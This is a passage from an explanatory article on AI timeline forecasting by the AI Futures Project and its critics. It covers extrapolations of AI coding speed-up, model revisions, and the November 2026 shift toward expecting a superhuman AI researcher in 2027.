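| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
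| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay came from accounting for diminishing returns. The forecasters had not noticed that their earlier model implicitly set β to 0, which meant that a permanent doubling of research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. They had also overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the period well before it could replace coders, and a bug caused about half of the overestimate.

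So three of the five years came from changes in how the model treats research, including the added experiment compute. The delay is about three and a quarter years if measured from the version of the old model with exponential growth in time horizons, which gave September 2028.

Part of the delay was later reversed. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months after the model's release, and Eli Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount.

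### Extrapolating the coding speed-up

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a forecasting method based on the coding speed-up instead of time horizons. It subtracts 1 from the speed-up to leave the part AI adds, and assumes this part grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 at the Automated Coder level.

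The part AI adds therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes log<sub>2</sub>(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months at 5 months each. Counting from mid-August 2026, this puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speed-up of 1.04 now | 44 | April 2030 |
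| Speed-up of 1.2 now | 33 | May 2029 |
| Speed-up of 4 now | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs a speed-up of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The choice of threshold makes little difference, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. The figure of 32 is the full model's median, which Kokotajlo reduced because AI can complete coding tasks less efficiently than people. The present speed-up matters more than the threshold. Kokotajlo treats the 1.04 from METR's second trial as something like a lower bound, and a speed-up of 2 is close to the rough updated estimate of 1.9 to 2.2 from METR's later pilot.

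The doubling time has the weakest support. The estimates in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, so the part AI adds grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Correcting for Claude Mythos Preview's unusually high capabilities lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower. The two surveys also covered different people. The 1.25 is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the 4 is a geometric mean.

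The AI Futures Project argues that staff's tendency to overestimate AI's help would not affect the trend much unless it had grown. This holds if staff exaggerate the part AI adds (the speed-up minus 1) by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate the whole speed-up by a constant factor, because subtracting 1 then magnifies the error when the speed-up is small. For example, dividing the 1.25 speed-up by the factor of 1.5 from METR's first trial gives 0.83, a slowdown. The part AI adds is then negative, so the doubling time can't be calculated.

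A reader raised the more basic objection that a large speed-up for human coders does not show that AI can work without them. Under the model's own formulas, if AI had unlimited capacity for 98% of coding tasks and could not do the rest at all, coders would be about 19 times as fast, but AI alone would produce nothing. Automating the last 2% might take months or years. The full model allows for such tasks, but the three-number version does not.

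Two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring because he had guessed the parameters before calculating the results. However, the same person made all three guesses, and Lifland had looked at the simple model's output before setting his own uplift parameters.

Kokotajlo also compared events with *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised the estimate to about 75%. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

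Lifland forecast a later date than the model did, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. He suggested that coding gains might slow if AI's reliability and honesty improved less quickly than its technical skill. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

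The August version also added the time needed to train a new model before software improvements take effect, which makes very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged as the predicted dates approached. One of the forecasters agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

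### The November 2026 revision

The forecasts changed again within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

All the forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. This milestone, roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, is more advanced than the Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

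| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Linear growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up staff report | Mid-2028 |

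The forecasters got the February date by discarding every simulation that did not match the new estimate. This method assumes that the unusual parameters of the few remaining simulations explain the surprise. If the model left out the real cause, filtering would select the wrong simulations. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the effect had been growing faster than that in most of the remaining simulations. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

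In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that extra experiment compute probably caused part of the acceleration. He later divided METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI directly. On that division, AI's own contribution to overall progress would be about 1.3-fold instead of 1.7-fold, which would remove much of the surprise.

Tadepalli also separates AI that can do AI research from AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that the second kind will arrive before 2028. METR's evidence concerns only AI research, and Tadepalli notes that progress in other fields might have to wait for data from those fields. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with shortening the forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

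Cotra calculates by simple extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. The idea-production equation implies that research effort would have to grow even faster for the acceleration to compound than for progress to continue at a doubled pace. A rise in AI's effect from 1.2-fold in May to 1.7-fold in November would be fast enough to suggest compounding, but both figures are uncertain estimates from one company.
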